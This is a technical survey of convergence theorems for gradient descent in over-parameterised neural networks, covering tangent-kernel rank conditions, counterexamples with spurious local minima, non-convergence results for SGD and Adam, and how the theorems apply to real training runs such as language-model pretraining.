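*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) extends the result to ReLU networks of any depth. It assumes that all inputs have length 1 and are at least δ apart, and it fixes one coordinate of every input to act as a bias. If each layer's width is at least some polynomial in n, the depth and 1/δ, gradient descent from a random start converges linearly with high probability.

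In a deep network, unlike a two-layer one, bounding each layer separately would let small errors double from layer to layer and require widths exponential in the depth. Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead show that, at a random start, signals keep roughly the same length through all the layers and distinct inputs stay about δ apart. They also show that small changes in the weights switch only a small fraction of the neurons on or off. Together, these facts imply that the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the loss, which is the PL* condition. Because ReLU has a kink, the usual bound on curvature does not hold, so they use a weaker "semi-smoothness" inequality that becomes closer to the usual one as the width grows.

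Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove a linear rate for SGD too, which is possible for the same reason as in linear regression with consistent data.

They acknowledge that their polynomials are large but do not state the exponents. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) gives n²⁴ as an example of the widths that earlier theorems for deep networks required. Its theorem allows a smaller width because of a better lower bound on the gradient and a tighter estimate of the distance the weights travel.

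*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) surveys other requirements. For SGD, Cao and Gu needed a width of order n⁷ in 2019. In 2020 Oymak and Soltanolkotabi reduced the requirement for two-layer networks to more than roughly n² parameters, which *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026) cites as the example of moderate over-parameterisation for shallow networks. Classification can need far less. Ji and Telgarsky proved that a width polynomial in the logarithm of n can be enough for two-layer ReLU networks with logistic loss. A classifier only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary, whereas squared loss reaches zero only if every prediction equals its label.

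### About as many parameters as examples

Fitting n arbitrary labels generally takes at least n parameters. A network whose hidden layers all have width m has about m² parameters between two of them, so in principle √n neurons per layer could be enough. Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2023), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, come within logarithmic factors of this limit. Earlier theorems for deep networks needed at least one layer with about n neurons, because they relied on the features in a single layer being linearly independent. Bombari and colleagues instead use the Jacobian for the weights between the last two hidden layers, which has a column for every pair of neurons across those layers.

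Their assumptions are a smooth activation function, layer widths that never grow by more than a constant factor from one layer to the next, and independent random inputs from a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian. The number of weights between the last two hidden layers must grow faster than n log⁸n. The paper then proves three things:

- With a standard random start, the tangent kernel is well conditioned at the start. This theorem does not follow the kernel through training.
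- For any labels, some choice of parameters fits the data as closely as desired. This says nothing about whether gradient descent finds it.
- From a specially constructed start, gradient descent converges linearly to zero loss.

The special start differs from standard practice in two ways. Each neuron in the last hidden layer has a twin with the same incoming weights and the opposite output weight, so every prediction starts at zero. The output weights also have d³n² times the standard variance. This makes the Jacobian very large without increasing the initial residual, which shrinks the ball in Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's theorem until the Jacobian barely changes inside it. Moving the start of the two-weight model from (2,0) to (10,0) has the same effect. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, the output weights would be about 8.5 billion times their standard size, and the step size would need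 to be correspondingly tiny.

The theorem does not settle whether plain gradient descent converges from a standard initialisation at this width. In an experiment with four-layer networks on random data, Bombari and colleagues found that the final training loss dropped from 1 to 0 once the widths reached the order of √n. The networks used a standard initialisation, but they also used ReLU activations and the Adam optimiser, so the experiment falls outside the theorem's setting.

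Other evidence suggests that a number of parameters close to n can be enough in practice. Bombari and colleagues cite experiments in which a network with about a million parameters fitted random labels on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and one with 24 million fitted random labels on 1.2 million ImageNet images. The ImageNet result applies only to classification. With 1,000 classes, an exact fit under squared loss would mean solving 1.2 billion equations with only 24 million parameters.

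Recent theorems relax other assumptions. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) gives an eigenvalue bound at initialisation for networks of fixed depth and width of order (n/λ₁)log(n/λ₁)log n, where λ₁ is the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel for the first layer. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) allows the parameters to move far from their initial values and needs only one block near the output to be wider than nd. But it guarantees convergence only to the neighbourhood of a stationary point, which may not be a global minimum. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* proves exponential convergence at a fixed finite width, but the result is for a preconditioned method similar to Gauss-Newton, which uses the Jacobian to rescale each step, and does not carry over to plain gradient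 descent.

The table evaluates these conditions for a single-output network with n = 50,000 and, where relevant, d = 3,072. It sets unspecified constants to 1, so the numbers indicate only the order of magnitude.

| Result | Requirement | For n = 50,000 | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, two layers | n⁶/λ₀⁴ neurons | at least 2.5 × 10²⁹ | zero loss |
| Earlier deep-network condition cited by Zou and Gu | n²⁴ neurons per layer | 6 × 10¹¹² | zero loss |
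| Cao and Gu, SGD | n⁷ neurons per layer | 8 × 10³² | convergence of SGD |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2020, two layers | n² parameters | 2.5 billion, or about 814,000 neurons | zero loss |
| Deep networks with one wide layer | n neurons in that layer | 50,000 | zero loss |
| Bombari and colleagues, standard start | n parameters, ignoring logarithms | 50,000, or 224 neurons per layer | well-conditioned kernel at the start |
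| Bombari and colleagues, special start | n parameters, ignoring logarithms | 50,000, or 224 neurons per layer | zero loss |
| *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* | (n/λ₁)log(n/λ₁)log n neurons per layer | 5.9 million if λ₁ = 1 | eigenvalue bound at the start |
| *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* | nd neurons in one block | 154 million | neighbourhood of a stationary point |

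The logarithms greatly increase the smallest entries. For n = 50,000, log⁸n is about 190 million, so n log⁸n is 9.4 trillion parameters, or about 3 million neurons in each of the last two hidden layers. The figure of 224 describes how the requirement grows with n, but the theorem does not apply at that width to a dataset of this size.

### Checking the rank condition before training

Most of these theorems either assume that λ₀ is positive or derive this from a condition on pairs of inputs. Physics-informed networks need a different condition. Such a network learns a function u that should satisfy a differential equation, and its training loss adds up the squared errors in the equation and its boundary conditions at chosen points. Each row of the Jacobian then corresponds to a constraint rather than an example, and several constraints may apply at the same point.

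*Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (Lyu, 2026) proves that for linear constraints the limiting kernel is nonsingular exactly when the constraints are linearly independent. The theorem covers two-layer networks with bias terms and a smooth, non-polynomial activation such as tanh, under mild conditions on the random initialisation. For constraints at individual points, linear independence can be checked by computing a rank at each point. For example, if three constraints at one point fix the values of u, u″ and u + u″, the third is the sum of the first two, so the kernel is singular at any width. If the third target is not also the sum of the first two, no function satisfies all three constraints.

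Ordinary regression is the special case in which every constraint fixes the value of u at some input. Constraints at different inputs are always independent, so the condition holds whenever the inputs are distinct. Even (1,0) and (2,0) are allowed, because the network has bias terms. Duplicate inputs violate the condition, as in cases B and C. Lyu also proves that if the constraints are dependent but the targets are compatible, gradient descent still reaches zero loss when the network is wide enough. In experiments with incompatible targets, the loss settled at 0.0625, the lowest value possible for those targets.

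Once the test shows that λ₀ is positive, Lyu gives a width, with explicit constants, at which the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays at least λ₀/2 throughout training and the loss falls geometrically. One term in this width is about 634/λ₀³ times a factor that depends on the smoothness of the network and the size of the initial error. To guarantee this convergence with 95% probability on eleven test problems, the required widths range from 9.3 × 10¹⁶ to 4.5 × 10³¹ neurons.

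Lyu trained networks of up to 16,384 neurons in 770 runs of 3,000 steps, covering the eleven problems at seven widths. The training loss ended lower than it started in every run. At width 16, only 17 of 110 runs kept at least half of the reference eigenvalue at every checkpoint, but every run at the larger widths did. The kernel therefore stayed well conditioned in these runs at widths more than twelve orders of magnitude below the width that the guarantee requires.

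A positive eigenvalue did not ensure fast training, however. In separate runs, Lyu made one constraint almost a copy of another. The kernel kept full rank, but its smallest eigenvalue shrank relative to the largest. When the targets distinguished the two constraints, the loss fell less in the same number of steps. The proof applies only to two-layer networks with linear constraints and full-batch gradient descent. In experiments with two and three hidden layers, the kernel also changed less as the width grew, but Lyu does not prove the corresponding theorem.

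## Can gradient descent get stuck although the rank condition holds almost everywhere?

Yes, it can. Where the Jacobian has full row rank, the gradient is zero only if the loss is zero. But gradient descent can converge to a point where the Jacobian loses rank without ever landing on it, and a large region of starting points can lead to the same such point. Theorems about wide networks often show that the set of such points has zero volume in parameter space, but this doesn't determine how many training runs converge to them.

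### Full rank and a zero gradient imply zero loss

Let K = JJᵀ be the tangent kernel. If the gradient Jᵀr is zero, then Kr = JJᵀr = 0. If J also has full row rank, K is invertible, so r = 0 and the model fits every label exactly.

In a nonlinear model, J usually has full row rank at some parameters and not at others. The exceptions often form a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like a curve in a plane. If we draw the starting parameters from a continuous distribution, they fall in such a set with probability zero, but this does not guarantee that training will reach zero loss.

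### A counterexample with one parameter

Suppose there is one training example, with label 10, and the model is f(θ) = θ³ − 3θ. The Jacobian is 3θ² − 3, which is zero only at θ = 1 and θ = −1. The only exact fit is at θ ≈ 2.613.

Gradient flow follows

dθ/dt = 3(θ² − 1)(10 + 3θ − θ³)

The last factor is positive everywhere below the exact fit, so the sign of θ² − 1 determines which way the parameter moves there. The parameter rises if it is below −1 and falls if it is between −1 and 1. Every start below 1 therefore ends at −1, where the prediction is 2 and the loss is 32, while starts above 1 reach the exact fit. With a standard Gaussian start, training fails 84% of the time.

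The point −1 is a spurious local minimum. The prediction has a local peak of 2 there, so any small move takes it further from 10. (The saddles of the two-weight linear network attract only a set of starts with zero volume.)

The table follows gradient descent from θ = 0 with step size 0.005.

| Step | θ | Kernel K | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 50 |
| 5 | −0.618 | 3.43 | 35.1 |
| 10 | −0.886 | 0.42 | 32.3 |
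| 20 | −0.992 | 0.002 | 32.0 |

The Jacobian has full row rank at every step of this run, but the kernel shrinks too fast. With one example, gradient flow gives dL/dt = −2KL, so

L(t) = L(0) exp(−2∫K dt)

The loss tends to zero only if the integral of K over time is infinite. From θ = 0, the integral is ½ log(50/32), or about 0.22. With several examples, the smallest eigenvalue of K replaces K in the formula, which then gives an upper bound on the loss. The ball argument in the previous section keeps that eigenvalue above a fixed positive number, so its integral is infinite.

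Whether gradient flow gets stuck also depends on the label. If we change the label from 10 to 0, the Jacobian stays the same, but the points 1 and −1 are now both local maxima of the loss, and gradient flow from every other starting point fits the label.

Extra parameters may or may not help. If we add a bias c, so that the prediction is θ³ − 3θ + c, the kernel is at least 1 everywhere and gradient flow always reaches zero loss. If we instead add a parameter φ so that the prediction is θ³ − 3θ − φ², the Jacobian vanishes at only two points of the plane. But gradient flow from any start with θ < 1 converges to θ = −1, φ = 0, where the loss is 32.

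### Networks with one wide layer

For networks, the rank condition can come from a single wide layer. Nguyen and Hein (2017), in *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, study fully connected networks whose activation function is strictly increasing and analytic (equal to its Taylor series near every point), such as the sigmoid or tanh. No two training inputs may be identical, and one hidden layer must have at least n − 1 units. Put that layer's outputs on the n examples into a matrix with one row per example, and add a column of ones for the bias. Their lemma states that the loss is at its global minimum, which is zero for squared loss, if

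- this feature matrix has rank n
- the gradient for the next layer's weights and biases is zero
- all weight matrices after the next layer have full column rank.

To prove this, let Δ be the table of derivatives of the loss with respect to the next layer's inputs, with one row per example. The gradient for that layer's weights is the transposed feature matrix times Δ. At a critical point this gradient is zero, and since the feature matrix has independent rows, Δ must be zero too. Backpropagation computes Δ from the corresponding table one layer later by multiplying by that later layer's weights and by the slopes of the activation function. The slopes are positive and the full-rank weights cannot turn a nonzero row into zero, so the later table is also zero. Repeating this step up to the output layer shows that the output errors are zero.

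The first condition fails only on a set of weights with measure zero. The feature matrix has rank n if at least one of its n by n submatrices has a nonzero determinant, and each of these determinants is an analytic function of the weights. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, so it is enough to find one choice of weights that makes one of the determinants nonzero. Nguyen and Hein construct such a choice.

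Their main theorem also covers some stationary points where the features lack rank. It requires the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, to be invertible for a group of weights that includes the next layer. This adds little for over-parameterised networks, because no point can meet the theorem's conditions if the wide layer has n or more units. By the theorem, any such point would be an exact fit. But at that width the next layer has more weights than there are equations, so at an exact fit some changes to these weights leave every prediction unchanged to first order, which makes the Hessian singular.

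Nguyen and Hein say they cannot rule out bad local minima whose later weights have low rank. They conjecture that none exist, because every neighbourhood of such a point contains full-rank weights that make the network more expressive. This reasoning is not a proof, because in the cubic model −1 is a local minimum even though every neighbourhood of it contains points where the Jacobian has full rank.

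Nguyen and Hein (2018), in *Optimization Landscape and Expressivity of Deep CNNs*, extend the result on independent features to convolutional networks. These networks reuse the same weights across an image, so a layer can have more units than there are training images without needing many weights. The first layer of the image classifier VGG has about 3 million units, compared with 1.2 million images in ImageNet, while the widest layer of ResNet has about 800,000. The result about stationary points applies only if a fully connected layer follows the wide one, and VGG's next layer is convolutional. VGG also has roughly 140 million parameters, far fewer than the 1.2 billion equations it would have to satisfy to fit ImageNet exactly under squared loss, so the Jacobian cannot have full row rank.

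When the wide layer feeds the output directly, we can avoid getting stuck by freezing the hidden weights at random values and training only the output weights. This is linear regression with a feature matrix of full row rank, so gradient descent reaches zero loss with probability one, though perhaps slowly. Gradient descent can get stuck only because training also moves the hidden weights. *Grassmannian Geometry and Global Convergence of Variable Projection for Neural Networks* (Dus, 2026) studies variable projection, which solves for the best output weights exactly and optimises only the hidden ones. Dus finds that the method's known properties at stationary points carry over to neural networks except where the feature matrix loses rank, and proposes a regularised version for those cases.

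### Block coordinate descent and independent inputs

A convergence proof must control the rank throughout training, and some methods make this possible. *Block Coordinate Descent for Neural Networks Provably Finds Global Minima* (Akiyama, 2025) assumes that the input matrix X has full row rank and that the slope of the activation function stays above a positive constant, as it does for leaky ReLU.

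The method introduces a target vector for each example at every hidden layer, and penalises any difference between a layer's output and its target. It works backwards from the output, adjusting each layer's weights and incoming targets with gradient steps. The first layer must then map the fixed inputs to the resulting targets. Because the activation function has an inverse, this amounts to linear regression, which has an exact solution for every list of targets when the input matrix has full row rank. The method initialises the later layers' weight matrices with all singular values between 3/4 and 5/4, and small weight steps keep those values bounded.

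Akiyama proves that the total loss, including the penalties, falls below any chosen ε. The number of gradient computations is proportional to n, the depth and log²(1/ε), up to further logarithmic factors. In a test with 500 examples of 600 features and four hidden layers of only 30 units, the loss fell steadily with the initial adjustment of the singular values but stalled at about 10⁻³ without it. If there are more examples than features, the first layer may not be able to match its targets, leaving an error that further training does not remove.

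The guarantee does not apply to ordinary gradient descent, which takes a different path. For standard ReLU, the method also needs skip connections and a step that removes negative targets.

### Gradient descent on general architectures

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, by Yuqing Wang, studies full-batch gradient descent and covers many more architectures. The networks consist of blocks that each add their output to their input, followed by a final layer that produces the prediction. The blocks can be feedforward, convolutional or attention layers, with or without normalisation, as long as they are analytic and grow no faster than a polynomial in their weights. This includes transformers with the smooth activation GELU, but not ReLU networks. The labels can be anything, but the inputs must come from a continuous joint distribution, so exact duplicates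 have probability zero.

The main structural assumption requires one layer to have more parameters than there are equations. For almost all values of the weights from that layer onwards, the Jacobian with respect to the layer's own weights must also have full row rank for some choice of n hidden inputs. Wang shows that a transformer satisfies this if its last feedforward block has more than nd hidden units, where d is both the input and output dimension. The proof uses only the first n of those units, because each output has its own weights, so a width of n appears to be enough. Analyticity then extends full rank from one choice of hidden inputs to almost all parameters and datasets.

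**The inequality along the path.** Gradient descent must also avoid the bad set at every later step. Wang proves that the starting points from which some step lands in the bad set have measure zero. This requires excluding finitely many step sizes and possibly rescaling the blocks by an arbitrarily small amount. At every step s, the smallest eigenvalue μₛ of the tangent kernel is then positive, and

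‖∇L‖² ≥ (2μₛ/n)L

where L is the loss averaged over examples. This looks like the PL* condition, but its constant depends on the current parameters and can shrink towards zero during training.

**Keeping the parameters bounded.** Choose a stationary point θ* and a tolerance ε. The "dissipative" condition requires

∇L(θ)·(θ − θ*) ≥ −ρ‖∇L(θ)‖²

at every point of a ball around θ* where the gradient is longer than ε. It limits how far a gradient step can push the parameters away from θ*. Every continuously differentiable loss satisfies it for some ρ, since the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that ρ = R/ε always works, where R is the radius of the ball. The radius the proof needs is given by

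R² = ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² + (4ρ + 2)L(0)/δ

for ρ ≥ 0, where θ₀ is the starting point and δ is a safety margin in the step size. Putting in ρ = R/ε gives a radius of about 4L(0)/(δε) when ε is small. The step size must be at most (2 − δ)/M, where M bounds the curvature near this ball, so a stricter tolerance can require much smaller steps.

**The conclusion.** For almost every start, gradient descent reaches the region where the gradient is no longer than ε. Until then, each step lowers the loss by at least ηδε²/2, so this takes at most 2L(0)/(ηδε²) steps. This part of the argument needs only bounded parameters and bounded curvature. What the rank condition adds is that each step multiplies the loss by at most

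1 − η(1 − ηM/2)(2μₛ/n)

Every such factor is below 1, but their product need not tend to zero.

A second theorem, on the loss landscape, states that every stationary point outside the measure-zero bad set has zero loss. Wang stresses that this does not guarantee global convergence, because gradient descent can approach a stationary point in the bad set from outside that set.

Gradient descent on the cubic model from θ = 0 ends with 64% of its initial loss, which is consistent with both theorems. The gradient tends to zero and the loss falls at every step, as in the first theorem. The only stationary point outside the bad set {1, −1} is the exact fit, as in the second.

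A small change makes the example satisfy Wang's general assumptions. Let the prediction be x + θ³ − 3θ − φ² for a single example with input x and label x + 10. This model adds a polynomial block to its input and has two parameters for one equation. Its Jacobian with respect to those parameters is zero at only two points. Gradient descent with small steps still converges to a loss of 32 from a large region of starting points, so these assumptions alone cannot guarantee zero loss. The wide transformers may have no such traps, but proving that would require further properties of their architecture.

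The theorem allows larger steps than most proofs for very wide networks, which usually require smaller steps as the width grows. Under a standard random initialisation and some further scaling assumptions, Wang's limit on the step size depends on the depth and on the smaller dimension of each weight matrix, not on the largest width.

### Spurious local minima in real networks

Traps like the one in the cubic model also occur in neural networks. Ibragimov, Mukhammadiev and Salimova (2026), in *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks*, classify every stationary point of a one-hidden-layer network with activation z³ and one input, when the target is a straight line. If the target is x on the interval from −1 to 1, the prediction is

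c + Σ vⱼ(wⱼx + bⱼ)³

and the loss is the integral of the squared error. All the functions involved are polynomials of degree at most 3, so this integral equals a weighted sum of squared errors at four fixed inputs. In effect, the problem has four equations and 3m + 1 parameters for m neurons.

With three or more neurons an exact fit exists, since x = [(x + 1)³ + (x − 1)³ − 2x³]/6. In the bad local minima, every bⱼ is zero, so every neuron computes a multiple of x³. Their best combined fit is 1.4x³, with a loss of 8/75, or about 0.107. To first order, small changes to the parameters can add multiples of 1, x² and x³ to the prediction, but not x, which the fit needs. The Jacobian therefore has rank three instead of four. It regains full rank when two neurons with nonzero wⱼ and vⱼ have different ratios bⱼ/wⱼ.

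Ibragimov and colleagues prove that such a point is a local minimum exactly when all the wⱼ and vⱼ are nonzero and just one neuron has a positive product wⱼvⱼ. Because the loss is analytic, gradient flow from every start close enough to such a minimum tends to the same loss of 8/75. The sign pattern is possible at any width, so an arbitrarily over-parameterised network can have full rank almost everywhere and still have a region of positive volume from which gradient flow gets stuck. If the signs of the products were random, this pattern would occur with probability m/2ᵐ, or about 1 in 50,000 for 20 neurons. This suggests that these minima become rarer as width grows, but it does not estimate how often training reaches one.

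With only two neurons, no exact fit exists, but the loss can come arbitrarily close to zero. For example, [(1 + εx)³ − (1 − εx)³]/(6ε) tends to x as ε shrinks, and its output weights grow without limit.

For ReLU networks, the rank condition can fail on a set with positive volume. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) proves that one-hidden-layer networks with ReLU-like activations have infinitely many spurious local minima for almost all practical datasets. It also gives examples of spurious local minima for smooth activations such as the sigmoid and tanh.

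Two ReLU neurons can exactly fit the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels 1, 0 and 1 by computing |x|. But gradient descent can get stuck if every neuron has incoming weight 1, bias 2 and output weight 0, and the output bias is 2/3. All the neurons are then active on all three inputs and stay active under small changes to the weights, so networks with nearby weights compute only straight lines. The best straight line for these labels is the constant 2/3, with loss 1/3, so this point is a local minimum however many neurons the network has. With standard Gaussian weights and biases, a neuron starts out active on all three inputs with probability 1/4, so all m neurons do so with probability 4⁻ᵐ. Such minima are compatible with theorems that guarantee convergence with high probability from a random start.

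Another construction adds a ReLU neuron that is inactive on every input to a smaller network. Small changes to this neuron have no effect, so a local minimum of the smaller network remains one in the larger network. *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Jentzen and Riekert, 2024) proves a general version of this and shows that ReLU training problems can have local minima at many different loss values.

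Spurious minima can matter in practice when the network is only just large enough. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) train a sum of k ReLU neurons on labels generated by another network of the same form and size, so an exact fit exists. The loss is an average over a Gaussian input distribution, so full row rank is impossible because there are infinitely many possible inputs and finitely many parameters. The problem resembles case B in that the network can fit these labels but not others. They prove, with computer assistance, that spurious local minima exist for every k from 6 to 20. In their experiments, training often ended in one, and more often for larger k.

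In the experiments, these minima were much rarer when the network had slightly more neurons than necessary. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves part of this for several infinite families of symmetric minima. Adding two neurons turns all of them into saddles and creates no new spurious minima. For one family, a single extra neuron is enough.

### Why SGD and Adam can miss the global minimum with probability near one

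Jentzen and Riekert also prove that, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a standard random initialisation, the probability that SGD fails to reach the global minimum of the loss tends to one as the width grows. This result, which also covers momentum, AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam, seems to contradict the convergence theorems for wide networks.

These methods can get stuck because a ReLU neuron that is inactive on every possible input has zero gradient, so they never move it. Each neuron has some chance of starting this way, and in a wide network at least one almost certainly does. Jentzen and Riekert prove that parameters with a loss close enough to the minimum cannot include an inactive neuron, because if a network cannot fit the target exactly, one more working neuron can always lower the loss.

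This argument fails if the network can fit the data exactly, because the remaining neurons may be enough to reach zero loss. Jentzen and Riekert exclude this case by assuming that no choice of parameters reproduces the target function. This assumption holds, for example, for a smooth curved target and continuously distributed inputs, because a ReLU network can compute only piecewise linear functions.

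*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2024) extends the result to deep ReLU networks and finite datasets. The probability of failure approaches one at least exponentially fast as the first hidden layer gets wider or the network gets deeper. Depth increases this probability because an entire layer may be inactive. *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* (2024) mentions a related result in which the network computes the same constant for every input throughout training.

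Do and colleagues assume that the inputs are distinct and that, with probability tending to one, the lowest possible training loss is positive. A sufficiently wide ReLU network can fit any labels on a fixed set of distinct inputs, so these assumptions require the number of examples to grow as the width grows. The convergence theorems for wide networks instead fix the dataset and use a network much larger than necessary to fit it.

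| Result | Exact fit possible? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence theorems for very wide networks | yes, for all labels | zero loss with high probability from a random start |
| Nguyen and Hein, 2017 | yes, for all labels | zero loss at stationary points that meet the rank conditions |
| Wang | yes, for all labels | small gradient from almost every start |
| Ibragimov and colleagues, three or more neurons | yes | some local minima are spurious |
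| Safran and Shamir | yes, for these labels | spurious local minima, often reached in experiments |
| Jentzen and Riekert | no | global minimum missed with probability tending to one |
| Do and colleagues | no | global minimum missed with probability tending to one |

Gradient descent may miss the global minimum and still reach a loss close to the optimum. Suppose a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons approximates x² between −1 and 1, and the loss is again the integral of the squared error. With standard Gaussian weights and biases, each neuron starts inactive on the whole interval with probability 1/4, so at least one does in 99.7% of starts. Gradient descent cannot reach the global minimum in those runs. With m active neurons, for even m, the lowest possible loss is 8/(45(m + 1)⁴). This is 9 × 10⁻⁷ with all 20 active and 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ with six inactive, compared with 0.18 for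 the best constant prediction. Training may end above these values, but Jentzen and Riekert point out that their theorem does not rule out local minima whose loss is close to optimal.

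## What do these theorems allow anyone to claim about how real networks train?

The theorems support firm claims about networks that meet their assumptions, but most large training runs do not. During pretraining, a language model has far fewer parameters than equations to fit, so its Jacobian cannot have full row rank. Even when a network has enough parameters, most proofs require training to stay close to a linear approximation, with small steps and squared loss. The theorems come closest to practice when someone fine-tunes a large trained model on a small dataset.

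### Counting the equations

With n examples and k outputs there are nk equations, so the Jacobian can have full row rank only if the model has at least nk parameters. When the Jacobian has full row rank, the tangent kernel is positive definite. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, for any pattern of training errors, some small movement of the parameters can then correct it.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10 classes, which give 500,000 equations. ResNet-20, a small image classifier common in experiments on training, has only about 270,000 parameters, fewer than the number of equations. The million-parameter network from the random-label experiments that Bombari and colleagues cite has more parameters than equations, although their own theorems cover only networks with one output. Data augmentation increases the number of equations. A common recipe shifts each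 image by up to four pixels in each direction and sometimes flips it, which gives 162 versions of every image and 81 million equations.

In language-model pretraining, every position in the text is an example. The input is the text before that position, and the model outputs a score for each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Kimi K2, an open model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters and a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, and it was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Even counting only one equation per training token gives about 15 equations per parameter. Counting one for every score gives roughly 2.5 million per parameter.

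The count for fine-tuning depends on the task. The table assumes a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers of width 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model's existing weight matrices and trains only pairs of thin matrices, whose products it adds to some of the frozen ones. Here it adapts two matrices per layer at rank 8.

| Training run | Equations | Trainable parameters | Full row rank possible? |
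|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | 500,000 | 270,000 | no |
| Million-parameter network on CIFAR-10 | 500,000 | 1 million | yes |
| The same network with augmentation | 81 million | 1 million | no |
| Pretraining Kimi K2 | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1 trillion | no |
| Fine-tuning to sort 1,000 texts into two classes | 2,000 | 7 billion | yes |
| The same task with LoRA | 2,000 | 4.2 million | yes |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 written answers of 500 tokens | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 7 billion | no |

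A smooth model that fails the count cannot fit every possible list of labels exactly, because the predictions it can produce have zero volume in the space of all label lists. It may still fit the labels it actually has, as in case B. A classifier also doesn't need an exact fit, since it can reproduce a written answer by giving the correct token the highest score at each position. Training may therefore still succeed when a model fails the count, but a theorem whose proof relies on full row rank cannot explain that success.

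### Repeated contexts in text

More parameters cannot remove the conflicts in text. Training documents often begin with the same marker, so the model predicts the first token of each from an identical input. If half the documents start with one word and half with another, the best prediction gives each word a probability of ½. Language models train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, and its average over these first words cannot fall below log 2, or about 0.69. The two kinds of document give the conflicting rows of case C, since their rows in the Jacobian are identical however wide the network is.

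As in case C, the sampling noise persists at the minimum, so SGD with a fixed step size does not settle. In the standard setup of *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the step size rises over the first 4% of training, stays constant, and decays over the last 20%.

Exact repeats become rare further into a document, so this floor on the training loss may be small. But when a model sees most of its text only once, the relevant loss is the expected loss on new text. That loss has a much higher floor, because even a perfect model can't predict with certainty how a sentence will continue.

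### Lazy training

Lazy training means that the parameters move so little that the model behaves like its linear approximation at the start,

f(θ₀) + J(θ₀)(θ − θ₀)

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2019), derived a test for it by comparing two effects of a small gradient step, the relative fall in the loss and the relative change in the Jacobian. Training is lazy if the first is much larger. For squared loss, this holds when

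|r(0)| · ‖D²f‖ / ‖J‖²

is much less than 1, where D²f contains the second derivatives of the predictions and everything is measured at the start. For the two-weight model uv with label 1, starting from v = 0, the ratio is 1/u². It is 1/4 at (2,0) and 1/100 at (10,0).

If the predictions start at zero, multiplying the model's output by a constant α divides this ratio by α. Laziness therefore depends on the output's scale, and even a model with one parameter can be lazy. The cubic model from the previous section, θ³ − 3θ with label 10, gets stuck at θ = −1 when it starts from zero, because its prediction has a local peak of 2 there. Multiplying the output by any α above 5 raises the peak above 10, so gradient flow reaches an exact fit before θ gets to −1. With α = 100 it stops at θ ≈ −0.033, almost exactly the linear approximation's solution.

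Chizat and colleagues prove in general that if the Jacobian has full row rank at the start and the predictions start at zero, a large enough α makes gradient flow converge exponentially fast to an exact fit, and the parameters move a distance of order 1/α.

A convergence proof has to show that the Jacobian keeps its rank until the residual is gone. The easiest way is to show that the Jacobian hardly changes, so the assumptions in these proofs tend to make training lazy. Large width has this effect in a two-layer network with the usual 1/√m scaling, and so do the huge output weights in Bombari and colleagues' special initialisation. With the smaller scaling 1/m, the neurons of a very wide network still move appreciably. Some convergence theorems do not require lazy training, including those for linearly independent inputs and for two-layer linear networks with unequal layers, but they cover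 much narrower classes of problem.

### How far tangent kernels move in practice

Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks with 50 neurons on 1,000 examples labelled by a three-neuron network. Larger starting weights made training lazier and raised the test loss. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 also did worse as they became lazier, and ended up no better than some classical linear methods.

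Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), measured when the kernel changes. They trained ResNet-20 and other networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, stopped at various points, replaced the network with its linear approximation at that point, and trained the approximation instead. The kernel changed rapidly at first, and within three to four epochs (passes through the data) it outperformed the kernel from the random start by a factor of 3. After that it kept changing at a steady rate. The linear approximation matched the fully trained network when it started 15% to 45% of the way through training.

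Later measurements agree that kernels move. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, tracked how well the kernel K aligns with the labels y, using

yᵀKy / (‖y‖²‖K‖)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. The alignment increased during training, and larger step sizes increased it more, in fully connected networks and in transformers. It also increased in a two-layer linear network trained on 200 random examples with 400 features. The feature matrix there has full row rank, so the rank condition by itself doesn't keep the kernel still.

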